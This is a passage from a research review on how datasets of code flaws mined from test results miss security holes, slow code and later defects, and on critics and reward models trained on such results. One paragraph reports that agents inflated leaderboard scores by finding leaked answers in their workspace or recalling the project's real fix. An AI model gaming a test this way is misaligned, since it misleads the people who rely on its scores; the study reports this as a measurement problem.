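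People and tests also observe different failures. A misplaced label on a chart is obvious to anyone who looks, but a test that only compares returned values will miss it. Paina and colleagues made sure that each project's test suite passed on the January snapshot, so a pipeline that ran the same tests on the same snapshots and kept the failures would have collected none of the 2,457 bugs. The maintainers' list is therefore a poor stand-in for an execution-mined dataset, even if people do prefer failures they can see. Other ways of running code may also miss bugs that people find. An agent that used property-based testing, which checks general rules on many generated inputs, found only 0.9% of the maintainers' bugs in the Python projects.

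The agents' instructions may explain part of the difference in bug types. Every agent received the same instructions to look for off-by-one errors, empty inputs and inverted checks, among other things, and agents reported more of these mistakes than maintainers fixed. The instructions can't be the whole explanation, because they also included race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of simultaneous tasks) and resource leaks, and agents did not report an unusual share of those.

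The instructions matter even more for non-functional flaws. The language model that built the list of maintainers' bugs was told to reject changes that only made the code faster or tidier, and the agents were told not to report style or code-quality problems that make no difference when the program runs. These exclusions help explain why wasteful computation makes up just 0.8% of the maintainers' fixes and 0.4% of the agents' reports, and why messy code has no category. The figures can't show how common such flaws are, because the study filtered out many of them before counting. The study also excludes a large group of security holes because the languages it covers, Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, prevent the memory errors that attackers exploit in languages such as C.

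The panel's check has the same limitation, because its judges had to try to write a proof of concept, a short program that triggers the bug by using the software as a real user would. They could confirm a bug that caused a wrong result, a crash, a hang, corrupted data or a security breach. The slow Faker lookup causes none of these. A judge might confirm a dormant security hole after working out an attack, but would have good reason to reject one it could not trigger. The check therefore favours flaws that can be demonstrated by running the code. The 84% fairly reflects whether agents can find bugs of that kind that maintainers haven't fixed, but it doesn't measure how many real flaws of other kinds the panel rejected.

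### From a skewed record to a critic's blind spots

Together, the studies strongly suggest that how people find bugs affects which bugs they record. Anyone building a training set can use code reviews to find maintainability problems, fix histories to find bugs that depend on an unusual environment, and agents to find logic errors that nobody has reported yet. A dataset of test failures will have too few of at least some of these.

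It is much harder to say how far short these records fall. Calculating a reveal probability requires the total number of flaws, including those nobody has found, and none of these methods provides it. Paina and colleagues tried to estimate how many of the January bugs maintainers would eventually fix by fitting three standard curves to the timing of the fixes so far. The curves gave about 13,000, 15,000 and 748,000, although all three fitted the observed period fairly well. None of these estimates includes bugs that nobody would ever fix.

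Which bugs a model misses depends on how people use it as well as on its training. With a single simple prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna found 0.9% of the maintainers' bugs. It found 7.6% when it searched the code in portions with extra background information, and 17.3% when it also reasoned for much longer. Its training was the same each time. Someone who saw only the first result might have blamed the training data for misses that a better procedure would have prevented.

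A model can also find kinds of bugs that are rare in a given record. Maintainers fixed only four bugs in which a program tried its matching rules in the wrong order, so that a general rule handled cases meant for a specific one. Agent runs reported an average of 66 such bugs each. Some of those reports may be wrong, but the models were clearly able to look for this mistake. A critic trained on the maintainers' fixes would have only four examples to learn from, but might still catch the mistake because of its pretraining. None of these studies trained a critic to test this.

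## Flaws found in code that had passed its tests

Researchers can estimate how many flaws tests miss by taking code that passed its tests and judging it by another standard. Several teams have done this with code written by AI agents. Some asked a project's maintainers whether they would accept the code, while others attacked it or ran tests written later. Most teams found flaws in a large share of the code.

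### What maintainers turned down

METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models, published one of these studies in March 2026. It paid four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 agent-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's issues. The agents ran on five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch. The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch into the project and, if not, gave their main reason.

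Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model that got 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' merge rates were still on average about 24 percentage points below their test scores. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

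METR also counted a patch as good enough if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this looser standard. The models' scores were again about half their test scores, so the gap isn't only due to maintainers being strict about final details.

Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem, or had bugs of their own. Others fixed it but broke something else in the project. Better tests could have exposed these functional faults. The remaining complaints were mostly about code quality, such as code that was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

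The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its patches passed without properly solving the issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, and GPT-5 wrote much lower-quality code than Anthropic's models. The flaws missing from a mined dataset therefore depend partly on which model wrote the code.

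METR's figures also give a rough estimate of the average reveal probability: roughly two thirds, if each of the five models attempted all 95 issues. That would make 475 attempts, of which 265, or 56%, passed the tests. Subtracting the 24-point gap leaves about 32% that were good enough to merge. So about 68 in every 100 attempts were not good enough, and the tests exposed 44 of those. This estimate is for whole patches, which can have several flaws each, and it averages over very different kinds of flaw.

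The tests rarely rejected valid patches. METR asked maintainers to review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and found this error in only one issue. Failing the tests was therefore good evidence of a flaw, although passing them was weak evidence of sound code, as in other positive-unlabelled data. People had already screened this benchmark for unfair tests, so an unscreened pipeline like BugPilot's may make this error more often.

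The study is less informative about how capable agents are. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after review, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The reviewers also worked without the automated checks that normally run on a new patch. The single attempt matters less for judging mined datasets, because a mining pipeline also takes the agent's first submission.

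An earlier and much smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), had similar results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of the patches and judged that none was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had problems with formatting or similar conventions, and one got the core task wrong. A linter, which checks code without running it, could have caught many of the formatting problems.

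These problems were about as common among the patches that failed. Formatting problems affected 73% of the failing patches and 75% of the passing ones, and other quality problems affected 64% and 50%. If larger samples gave the same result, passing the tests would be almost useless as a sign of quality, but only four patches passed, which is far too few to establish that.

### Code that is harder to build on

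A single run of a program can't show that it is hard to maintain, but the next attempt to change it might. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for maintainability problems at that stage.

Researchers took issues from four coding benchmarks, emptied the functions involved in each issue, and had an agent rewrite them. They kept the rewritten code only if it passed all the existing tests and did not already solve the issue. Then they had an agent attempt each issue twice, once starting from the agent-written code and once from the original human-written code. Both versions had passed the same tests, so a difference in success rate suggests that one was harder to build on.

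In 16 comparisons, covering four models and four benchmarks, agents did worse on agent-written code 12 times, better three times and equally well once. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for the open model GLM 4.7 on the multi-file tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The largest gain was 6.2 points, but it came from only 16 tasks. The drop averaged about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 points for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

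Standard measures of messy code, such as length and number of branches, did not help predict when only the human version would lead to success. Whether the agent had changed how a function handles bad input or errors was a better predictor. For instance, the human version might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version continues with an empty value. When the agent had made such a change, the odds that only the human version would lead to success were 1.83 times as high.

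A function that handles bad input differently has changed its behaviour, but the tests missed the change because none of them supplied that input. Some of what looks like poor maintainability is therefore a functional difference that another test could have revealed. This share seems small, because a language model that examined individual failures traced only about 21% of them to such a change. The causes of most of the others are unknown.

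The evidence that agents' code is harder to maintain is fairly weak. The agents made one attempt per task, so chance may explain some of the differences. The human version may also have had an advantage, because the project's developers wrote the later tests for a codebase that contained it. The study did not include the newest models available in late 2026, which could do better or worse.

Even if the effect is real, it would be hard to use in a training set. A gap of a few points appears only across many tasks, and a failed follow-up change could have many causes. The method can provide evidence that a model tends to write code that is hard to build on, but it can't reliably identify which programs to label as flawed.

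### Defects that surfaced months later

Users find some flaws that tests miss. A contributor to the testing tool pytest changed how it recognises a virtual environment, a self-contained installation of Python. The change passed its tests and a review, but twenty-three days later users reported that pytest was collecting test files from inside installed packages. The new code looked for a marker file that environments made with conda, a popular package manager, do not have.

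Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected cases like this into a benchmark called Foresight-SWE. They searched 35 open-source projects for pairs of changes in which the second repaired a defect the first had introduced. They kept a pair only if the second change came with a test that failed on the code right after the first change and passed after the repair. Of 11,609 candidates, 492 pairs were usable, and they built the benchmark from 212 of those. The repair came a median of 88 days after the original change.

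The researchers then gave agents the first task without mentioning the later defect. On average, the 11 models passed the tests for the first change on 60.7% of the tasks, but passed them and also avoided the later defect on only 14.8%. So about three quarters of the solutions that passed would have needed a repair later. The best model, Claude Opus 5, passed the tests on 77.8% of the tasks and did both on 24.5%.

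In every benchmark task, a human developer had made the mistake and the project had accepted it. These tasks are therefore unusually easy to get wrong, and the rate in ordinary work should be lower than three quarters.

The benchmark includes only defects that some test can expose, so a different test could have caught each of these. But some of the tests would have been much harder to think of than others. In 129 of the 212 cases, the program finishes without reporting an error but gives a wrong answer, and the later test fails on an assertion, which compares the program's result with the expected one. In the other 83 cases, the program raises an exception, meaning that it reports an error and usually stops.

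A mining pipeline that generated many more inputs and checked for errors might find some of the 83 defects that raise an error, but it would also need a test oracle with the correct results to find the 129 silent ones. The agents completed the task and avoided the defect less often when the defect was silent (12.5% of cases) than when the program raised an error (18.5%).

Many of the missed defects were simple to repair. A language model estimated that 125 of the 212 repairs would take a developer less than 15 minutes. In one task, an agent had to change the order of steps in a library that builds classes from a list of fields. Users could supply the fields as a generator, which Python can read only once. The reordered code read it twice and got no fields the second time. Copying the fields into a list first fixes the problem in one line, but all 11 models missed it.

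The models' main difficulty was noticing such defects. Five of them solved the later problem in 91.2% of cases on average when given a description of it, but had avoided it in only 19.9% of cases while completing the original task.

Foresight-SWE includes only defects that maintainers eventually found and that a test can reproduce. It therefore does not cover messy code or the many bugs that, according to the PROBE study, maintainers leave unfixed for years.

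### Working code with security holes

Researchers have tested for hidden security holes more directly by running two sets of tests on the same code. One set checks whether the code works, and the other checks whether it is safe from particular attacks.

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called SusVibes from security fixes in open-source Python projects. For each fix, they took the version just before it, deleted the feature that contained the vulnerability, and asked an agent to write the feature again. The functional tests came from the old version of the project, and the security tests came from the fix. They kept only the 186 tasks where the old, vulnerable code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests.

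The agent that completed the most tasks, SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, passed the functional tests on 57.0% of them and both the functional and security tests on 11.8%. So 79% of its solutions that passed the functional tests failed the security tests.

One of these solutions was a password check for Django. When a user has no usable password, the safe version runs a dummy check so that it takes about as long as a real one. The agent's version returned an answer immediately. The answer was correct, but an attacker who times the responses can work out which usernames exist. A test that checks only the answer can't reveal this flaw, but Django's developers had added another kind of test that can.

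Newer models do better on tasks of this kind. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, reports results from a leaderboard run by Endor Labs, a company that sells security software. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 passed the functional tests on 87.2% of tasks and both the functional and security tests on 37.4%, so 57% of the patches that passed the functional tests still had the vulnerability.

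Haynes gives an example from the compiler for the Vyper programming language. When a program assigns an array to itself, the compiler must copy the array's data before storing its new length. If it stores the length first, the program can write outside the memory set aside for the array. All of the project's functional tests pass with the steps in either order.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested six recent models on 450 tasks in seven languages. They based the tasks on 150 real vulnerabilities and asked for each piece of code in three sizes, from single functions to whole sections of a project. The models passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best model, Claude Fable 5, passed both the functional and security tests on 25.1%.

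In Wu and colleagues' study, experts rejected many of the security tests that came with the vulnerabilities, because they inspected the code's text and an agent could sometimes pass them by adding the right comment. The replacement tests attack the running program and check what happens. As a control, the team pasted the text of each fix into the vulnerable code as comments and checked that it still failed the new tests.

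In one task, an agent had to rebuild a service that imports files in YAML, a common format for settings. Moonshot's Kimi K3 wrote a 207-line version, ran 33 checks of its own and fixed a bug they revealed. Its code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests because it read the files with a standard loader that lets an uploaded file create arbitrary objects. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe loader and passed every test.

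The table compares some of these results. "Works" means the code passed the functional tests, and "safe" means it also passed the security tests.

| Source | Model | Works | Works and safe | Share of working code with the hole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Haynes, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |
| Haynes, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
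| Haynes, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |
| Wu and colleagues, October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| Wu and colleagues, with a security reminder | GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 46.2% | 47% |

These rates are high partly because of how the researchers chose the tasks. Each task comes from a place where real software once had a security hole, and the functional tests had to pass on the version with the hole. Wu and colleagues also favoured vulnerabilities with large fixes in large projects. Their functional tests average only 11 per task, so code that counts as working has met a fairly low standard.

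The rate is lower on a benchmark that does not start from past mistakes. Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *BaxBench*, had models write the server side of web applications and then attacked the results. In their original experiments, the best model got 62% of the programs right, and the attacks succeeded on about half of the correct programs. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports that 86.2% of programs on the same benchmark were correct and 56.1% were both correct and safe, so about 35% of the correct programs had a security hole. With a general reminder to follow good security practice, this fell to 22%. The tasks still offer many opportunities for security mistakes, so even 22% may be too high for software in general.

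The true rates could also be higher than the measured ones. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) explains that a successful attack proves a program is vulnerable, but a program that withstands every attack tried may still be vulnerable to another.

These studies count only holes that a test can reveal, but some tests are much harder to write than others. In Wu and colleagues' results, models wrote working and safe code on 34.3% of tasks where the danger was a memory error, but on only 0.7% of those where it was revealing private information. A memory error is wrong in any program, but whether a response reveals too much depends on who is allowed to see what, and the task descriptions did not say. Someone would have to decide on that policy before anyone could write a test. An execution-mined dataset is therefore likely to be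 especially short of such flaws.

Endor Labs' results support the worry that better models make the bias worse. GPT-5.6 Sol failed the functional tests on 32% of the tasks, and its successor GPT-6 Astra failed them on 18%. But both models produced patches that worked and still had the vulnerability on about 48% of tasks. Functional tests therefore exposed 41% of the older model's unacceptable patches and 27% of the newer one's. The 27% may be too high, because Astra ran out of time on 29 tasks and returned nothing, which would account for most of its functional failures. A pipeline that kept only functional failures would collect fewer bugs from the newer model, although hidden vulnerabilities were about as common.

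Compagna (2026), also at Endor Labs, found that some earlier scores on this leaderboard were inflated because agents had found leaked answers in their workspace or recalled the project's real fix. After the company rescored the agents, the large gap between working code and safe code remained.

Undetected vulnerabilities can also spread within a project. Sun and colleagues gave agents pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was safe. GPT-5.6 Sol's code compiled and withstood a known attack 91% of the time when the similar code was safe, and 42% when it was not. Across five models, the gap averaged 35 percentage points.

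A mining pipeline could therefore collect many new changes that repeat one old flaw and still pass their tests. If the trainers label those changes clean, the copies would do more harm than the same number of unrelated labeling mistakes, because the critic would have a consistent pattern to learn from.

### Slow code

None of these studies measured how often agents write code that works but is needlessly slow. METR's reviewers could have rejected a patch for being slow, but their form had no separate category for it. Benchmarks such as GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency measure how well an agent can make a program faster when asked, not how often it writes slow code when nobody has mentioned speed.

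Extreme slowness can show up in other tests. Wu and colleagues' experts examined 20 failed attempts by Qwen3.8-Max and found that many of the problems appeared when the code ran. These included programs that deadlocked waiting for themselves, regular-expression searches that took far too long, and page-rendering code whose running time grew with the square of the input size. An ordinary slowdown, like the one in the Faker lookup, would be much less likely to fail a test without a strict time limit.

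### What this means for critics

These results are good evidence that datasets mined by running code are biased toward observable failures. In Haynes's report, 156 of Claude Fable 5.1's patches passed the functional tests, but 89 of them still had the security hole. A pipeline that stored only failures would have kept none of the 156, and a pass/fail dataset would have marked them all as good. Both would have treated the patches that METR's maintainers turned down and the defects in Foresight-SWE the same way. Tests miss real flaws, including serious ones, and they miss some kinds more than others.

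These studies are much weaker evidence that a critic trained on such data would miss those flaws, because the models were writing code, and a model that writes a flaw may still be able to recognise it.

When an agent had written vulnerable code, Sun and colleagues asked it to review that code for bugs. The agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases on average, so they could often detect the flaw but did not apply that ability while writing. When asked why they had written the code that way, in 76.5% of cases the agents pointed to similar code elsewhere in the project.

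These results do not show that the models would make good critics. Sun and colleagues asked these questions only about vulnerable code, so they did not measure how often the same models would raise a false alarm about safe code. Asking a model to look for bugs also gives it a strong hint, which a critic that returns a single score for a long patch may not get.

When Wu and colleagues added a sentence asking for secure code to every task, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions that both worked and were safe rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Again, the model had relevant knowledge that it hadn't used without the reminder. But the reminder did little to prevent security holes that reveal private information, which suggests that the model lacked some of the necessary knowledge or the context to apply it.

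In Foresight-SWE, Patel, Liao and colleagues had each agent review its own finished work and fix any problems it found. This helped some models much more than others.

| Model | Task completed, before review | Task completed, after review | Completed and defect avoided, before | Completed and defect avoided, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8% | 68.4% | 24.5% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 69.8% | 18.4% | 24.1% |
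| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.9% | 57.1% | 17.0% | 18.4% |

All three models avoided more of the later defects after reviewing their work, but they also broke some solutions that had been passing. The agents both found and repaired the problems, so the figures don't show whether the review missed a remaining defect or found it and repaired it badly. A critic only has to find the problem, so it might do better than these figures suggest, but it might also raise many wrong objections.

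These experiments measure how well general models notice hidden flaws. They don't show how further training on test results would affect that ability. Wu and colleagues suggest that training agents to pass tests may be one reason the agents overlook some security problems, but they did not compare models with different training.

The security benchmarks could supply examples for such a comparison between critics, since each task includes two working versions of the code, one with a known vulnerability and one without it.

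## Experiments with critics trained on test results

Several teams have trained critics on test results and published figures relevant to the argument, although none set out to measure which flaws their critics would miss. There are good reasons to train critics this way. Labels are easy to obtain, and *Aletheia* (2026) reports that code verifiers trained with rewards based on test results can supervise much larger coding models.

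### How a test result becomes a training signal

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic that gives written advice. Their method, CTRL, starts from the open model Qwen2.5-Coder and uses 18,820 programming-contest problems with tests.

They first ran model-written solutions and gave the critic a hint based on each result. If a program failed some tests, the hint contained the error message and the failing case. If it failed all of them, the hint suggested starting again, and if it passed, the hint asked for brief positive feedback. They then trained the critic to write the same critiques without the hints, from only the problem and the code. At this stage, a slow program that passed its tests, like the Faker lookup, would teach the critic to praise slow code.

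In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the critic comments on a program, a second model rewrites the program using the comments, and the critic receives a reward of 1 if the new version passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. Training favours critiques that score above the average for the same program, so the critic learns nothing from a program when all the critiques of it lead to passing code. A remark about a security hole therefore neither raises nor lowers the reward if the rewritten program still passes. This is milder than Hu and Chong's scheme, which penalises a critic for rejecting any passing code.

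On a set of hard contest problems, one round of the trained critic's advice raised Qwen2.5-Coder's success rate from 7.9% to 11.8%, and five rounds raised it to 16.2%. Five rounds also raised the success rate of GPT-4o, a stronger model, from 20.6% to 25.5%.

The critic's advice also caused more programs to time out. On LiveCodeBench, another set of contest problems, 10.5% of Qwen2.5-Coder's original solutions timed out, compared with 16.6% after the critic's advice and 8.9% after advice from GPT-4o. Xie and colleagues suggest that the critic encourages more comprehensive solutions, which take longer to run. The reward may have contributed, because a fast wrong program and a correct but far too slow one both earn 0, so advice that turns the first into the second isn't penalized.

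This is weak evidence that training on tests made the critic more likely to overlook slow code. A timeout counts as a failed test, so the reward discouraged code slow enough to time out, and there is no timeout rate for the same critic before training. In one published example, the trained critic's feedback mentions "inefficient query handling" alongside an outright bug. Xie and colleagues leave efficiency and safety to future work.

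### Teaching a critic to name the failure

Cao and He (2026) trained a coding model and a critic together in *ExecuCritic*. For each problem, the coder writes eight programs and the system runs them. The critic learns to predict which ones pass and to score each passing program at least 0.2 higher than each failing one, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also learns to label each failure as one of seven types: syntax, import, type, assertion, timeout, runtime exception or unknown. None of these labels covers insecure or untidy code.

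The critic's scores then influence the coder's training. For each program, the training signal is

A + 0.5 × ρ × S,

where A measures how the program's test result compares with the average for the eight, S does the same for the critic's score, and ρ is the correlation between the critic's ranking and the test results. If the critic disagrees with the tests, ρ shrinks and its opinion counts for less.

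This protects the coder from a bad critic, but it can also exclude a good critic's rankings. Suppose four of the eight programs pass, and two of those four are very slow. A critic that ranks the two slow programs last and the other two passing programs first has a correlation of zero with the test results, so its rankings have no effect on the coder's training. A critic that ignores speed and ranks all four passing programs first has a correlation of about 0.87.

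Cao and He compared the full system with a coder trained on test results without a critic. This table shows the percentage of 250 problems on which each failed, by type of error.

| Type of error | Without critic | With critic | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import or wrong library call | 9.7% | 6.4% | 34% |
| Type or numerical precision | 7.6% | 5.5% | 28% |
| Runtime exception | 6.7% | 4.8% | 28% |
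| Boundary or index | 14.0% | 10.2% | 27% |
| Timeout | 6.1% | 4.7% | 23% |
| Failed assertion | 16.8% | 13.9% | 17% |
| Deep logic | 18.3% | 15.1% | 17% |

All of these are observable failures. Timeouts fell with ExecuCritic, whose critic had to learn "timeout" as a label, but rose with CTRL. This is consistent with critics learning what their training data records, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to be sure. The table also counts errors left in finished programs, so it reflects the coder's skill as well as the critic's.

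Cao and He acknowledge that every training problem needs an executable test oracle. Tasks such as refactoring and documentation would need another kind of check. Neither their study nor CTRL tested whether the critic could recognise a flaw in code that passes its tests.

### Five ways for one program to be better than another

Reward models are critics that return only a score, which developers use to train other models or to choose among their answers. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) tested more than 50 reward models on about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages. One program in each pair is better on one of five criteria: functional correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, or security. Many of the pairs are code from a real project before and after developers changed it. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it rates the better program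 higher, so guessing would give 50%.

One of the models, AceCodeRM-7B, learned almost entirely from test results. In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write about 20 tests for each coding question and deleted any test that a stronger coding model's solution failed. They then collected 16 answers to each question from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and paired good answers with bad ones. The good answer had to pass more than 80% of the tests and beat the bad one by more than 40 percentage points. The bad answer had to pass at least one test, which removed programs that failed because of a trivial syntax error. They trained the same Qwen model on the resulting pairs, about 300,000 in total, to score the good answer higher.

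The table compares AceCodeRM with three other reward models in Paul and colleagues' results.

| Model | Functional | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-7B | 82.5% | 55.5% | 60.6% | 59.4% | 57.6% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7% | 57.9% | 40.5% | 46.4% | 49.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87.3% | 64.6% | 71.6% | 75.1% | 75.0% |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4% | 61.3% | 72.3% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
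| Themis-RM-8B | 91.8% | 83.7% | 92.0% | 86.1% | 93.3% |

AceCodeRM-7B seems to fit the predicted pattern. It is good at telling working code from broken code but only slightly better than chance at everything else.

But training on test results can't be the whole cause, because Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose reward model, has a similar weakness. Its functional score is about 16 points higher than the average of its other four scores, compared with about 24 points for AceCodeRM-7B. None of the earlier models that Paul and colleagues tested scored above 67.1% on speed. The speed pairs may be harder, since many contain two correct contest solutions that differ only in how fast they run.

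The remaining difference between AceCodeRM-7B and Skywork could come from the training data, but the two also started from different language models. The larger AceCodeRM's results are another reason for caution. It scores below 50% on three criteria, and its functional score is lower than the smaller model's, although it usually did better than that model in Zeng and colleagues' own experiments. A lack of slow or insecure training examples wouldn't explain the lower functional score. Paul and colleagues found that most existing reward models did much worse on changes from real projects than on contest code, which could be part of the reason.

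A small model can avoid this weakness. Paul and colleagues trained their own reward models on examples of all five criteria, and even the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 80.0% on speed. These models may have had an advantage because the team built much of the training data the same way as the benchmark, though from different projects and an earlier period.

### One model before and after training on tests

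CodeScaler allows a closer comparison because it is a Skywork model trained further on test results. To build it, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a coding model attempt 24,000 contest problems eight times each as it learned from the tests. They paired solutions that passed every test with solutions to the same problem that failed at least one, which gave them 52,574 pairs. They also added some pairs in which the worse program solved a different problem. They trained Skywork models of three sizes on these pairs.

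Paul and colleagues tested the models before and after this training. The table shows the change in each score, in percentage points.

| Size | Functional | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | +0.2 | −3.4 | +0.7 | −1.6 | −1.7 |
| 4 billion | −0.8 | −0.8 | −1.4 | −2.3 | −2.6 |
| 1.7 billion | −1.5 | −2.5 | +0.7 | −1.4 | −4.0 |

Scores for speed, readability and security fell at all three sizes, and security always fell further than functional correctness. This is the best evidence so far that training on test results can make a critic worse at noticing other flaws.

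The effect is small, however. The benchmark has about 990 security pairs, so the largest model's drop of 1.7 points is about 17 pairs, and chance could explain some of the changes. After the training, that model still rated the safer program higher in 73.3% of pairs.

The training also changed the kind of program the models saw, not just the kind of flaw. All the new examples were contest programs, so a model trained on slow and insecure contest programs might also have become worse at judging changes to real projects. Zhu and colleagues did not train such a model, since they were trying to improve judgements of correctness. Learning from test results can evidently help with some very different tasks. On another benchmark, their training improved the 8-billion-parameter model's judgement of chat answers from 80.6% to 83.0% and of mathematics from 75.0% to 79.9%.

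Zhu and colleagues also looked at CodeScaler's mistakes. The wrong solutions it scored highest were on average 28% longer than the correct ones it scored highest. The correct solutions it scored lowest tended to be short, and they divided the work into separate functions more often than the incorrect ones it scored lowest. In one example, a correct solution of 278 characters scored 3.97, while an incorrect one of 661 characters scored 7.53. A coder rewarded according to these scores might write code that is longer and harder to maintain. But the researchers did not check whether Skywork already had this bias.

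The quality of the tests also mattered. Zhu and colleagues built a second reward model using a dataset with automatically generated tests, then used each reward model to train a coder. The coder trained with the original reward model solved 16.0% of Codeforces problems, and the one trained with the second solved 11.6%. The datasets also contained different problems, so weak tests may not account for the whole difference.

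### What functional examples taught about other flaws

Paul and colleagues also trained versions of their 8-billion-parameter model on examples of only one criterion. Each row in this table is a different version.

| Training examples | Functional | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional only | 90.3% | 58.8% | 70.1% | 62.3% | 75.6% |
| Speed only | 74.9% | 82.7% | 66.5% | 60.2% | 69.3% |
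| Memory only | 70.0% | 67.8% | 83.7% | 56.3% | 68.7% |
| Readability only | 76.6% | 60.2% | 70.6% | 71.1% | 67.7% |
| Security only | 78.7% | 60.1% | 73.1% | 58.8% | 87.3% |
| All five | 91.8% | 83.7% | 92.0% | 86.1% | 93.3% |

The model trained only on functional examples judged security correctly in 75.6% of pairs, which suggests that such training still teaches a critic something about security. It did better on security than the models trained only on speed, memory or readability. Paul and colleagues explain that other kinds of improvement often come with functional changes. For example, a developer who closes a security hole may also change how the program handles bad input, and a critic trained on functional flaws might detect that change.

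However, this model scored lowest of the six on speed, at 58.8%, 24 points below the model trained only on speed. Training a model to spot wrong results may not help it much with code that is correct but slow.

It is unclear how much of the 75.6% came from the functional examples. The general-purpose Skywork model of the same size scored 75.0% on security, so the examples may have added little to the model's existing ability.

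The functional examples were also only partly mined by running code. Some came from contest datasets, others were changes to real projects that several language models had agreed were bug fixes, and others were errors inserted into working answers. Bug fixes from real projects can correct flaws that the tests at the time had missed. A critic trained only on failed tests would have a narrower set of examples and might transfer less.

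In this experiment, adding the other four criteria to the training data did not make the model worse at judging correctness. Its functional score was 91.8% when trained on all five criteria and 90.3% when trained on functional examples alone.

### A critic tested on real coding sessions

The studies of reward models used pairs of programs that researchers had already labelled. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead asked whether a critic could predict what happened to an agent's code in real use, using records from OpenHands, a platform for coding agents. The critic reads everything the agent did in response to a user's request and predicts whether the work succeeded.

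Real sessions don't come with a test result for each request, so the researchers used two substitutes. One was whether the project merged the pull request, the set of changes that included the work. The other was code survival, the share of lines written for a request that remained in the final merged version. They could measure survival for only about 4% of the requests.

They measured the critic's accuracy by its AUC, or area under the curve. The AUC is the chance that the critic gives a randomly chosen successful piece of work a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. A perfect critic has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

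A critic trained only on 4,238 attempts at benchmark tasks, labelled by unit tests, was no better than guessing at predicting merges (AUC 0.48) or survival (AUC 0.45). Critics that also trained on real sessions had AUCs of up to 0.64 for merges and 0.69 for survival.

Wang and colleagues conclude that passing unit tests is a poor guide to success in real use. They may be right, but the result has several other possible explanations.

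The critic was also poor at the task it was trained for, which was picking attempts that pass the tests. On SWE-bench Verified issues where some of eight attempts had passed and others had failed, picking an attempt at random gave a passing one 57.9% of the time, while picking the one the critic rated highest did so only 45.6% of the time. Its results are therefore weak evidence about whether passing tests predicts real success.

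The critic's AUC on SWE-bench was 0.59, which seems inconsistent with such bad choices. One possible explanation is that AUC compares attempts at different issues, so a critic can raise its AUC by recognising easy issues. Choosing the best attempt requires comparing attempts at the same issue. The critic also had to compare attempts by two models, and its choices were better than random among Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts but worse than random among Claude Opus 4.5's.

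The sessions also differed from the benchmark tasks. In a benchmark task, the agent receives one request and works alone until it finishes. Real users often correct the agent or change their minds halfway through. Benchmark tasks include no such interruptions, so a critic trained on them might do badly on real sessions even if its labels covered every flaw.

Training on real sessions didn't guarantee a good result either. Wang and colleagues trained three critics on the same survival data and on descriptions of the agents' behaviour, such as whether an agent had tested its work properly. The critic with an AUC of 0.69 was trained to count work as successful only if every line survived. Another, trained to require at least half the lines to survive, had an AUC of 0.54. The third was trained to predict the exact share of surviving lines and had an AUC of 0.51. Changing the training target alone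 therefore changed the AUC by up to 0.18, compared with a gap of 0.24 between the best critic and the one trained only on benchmark tasks.

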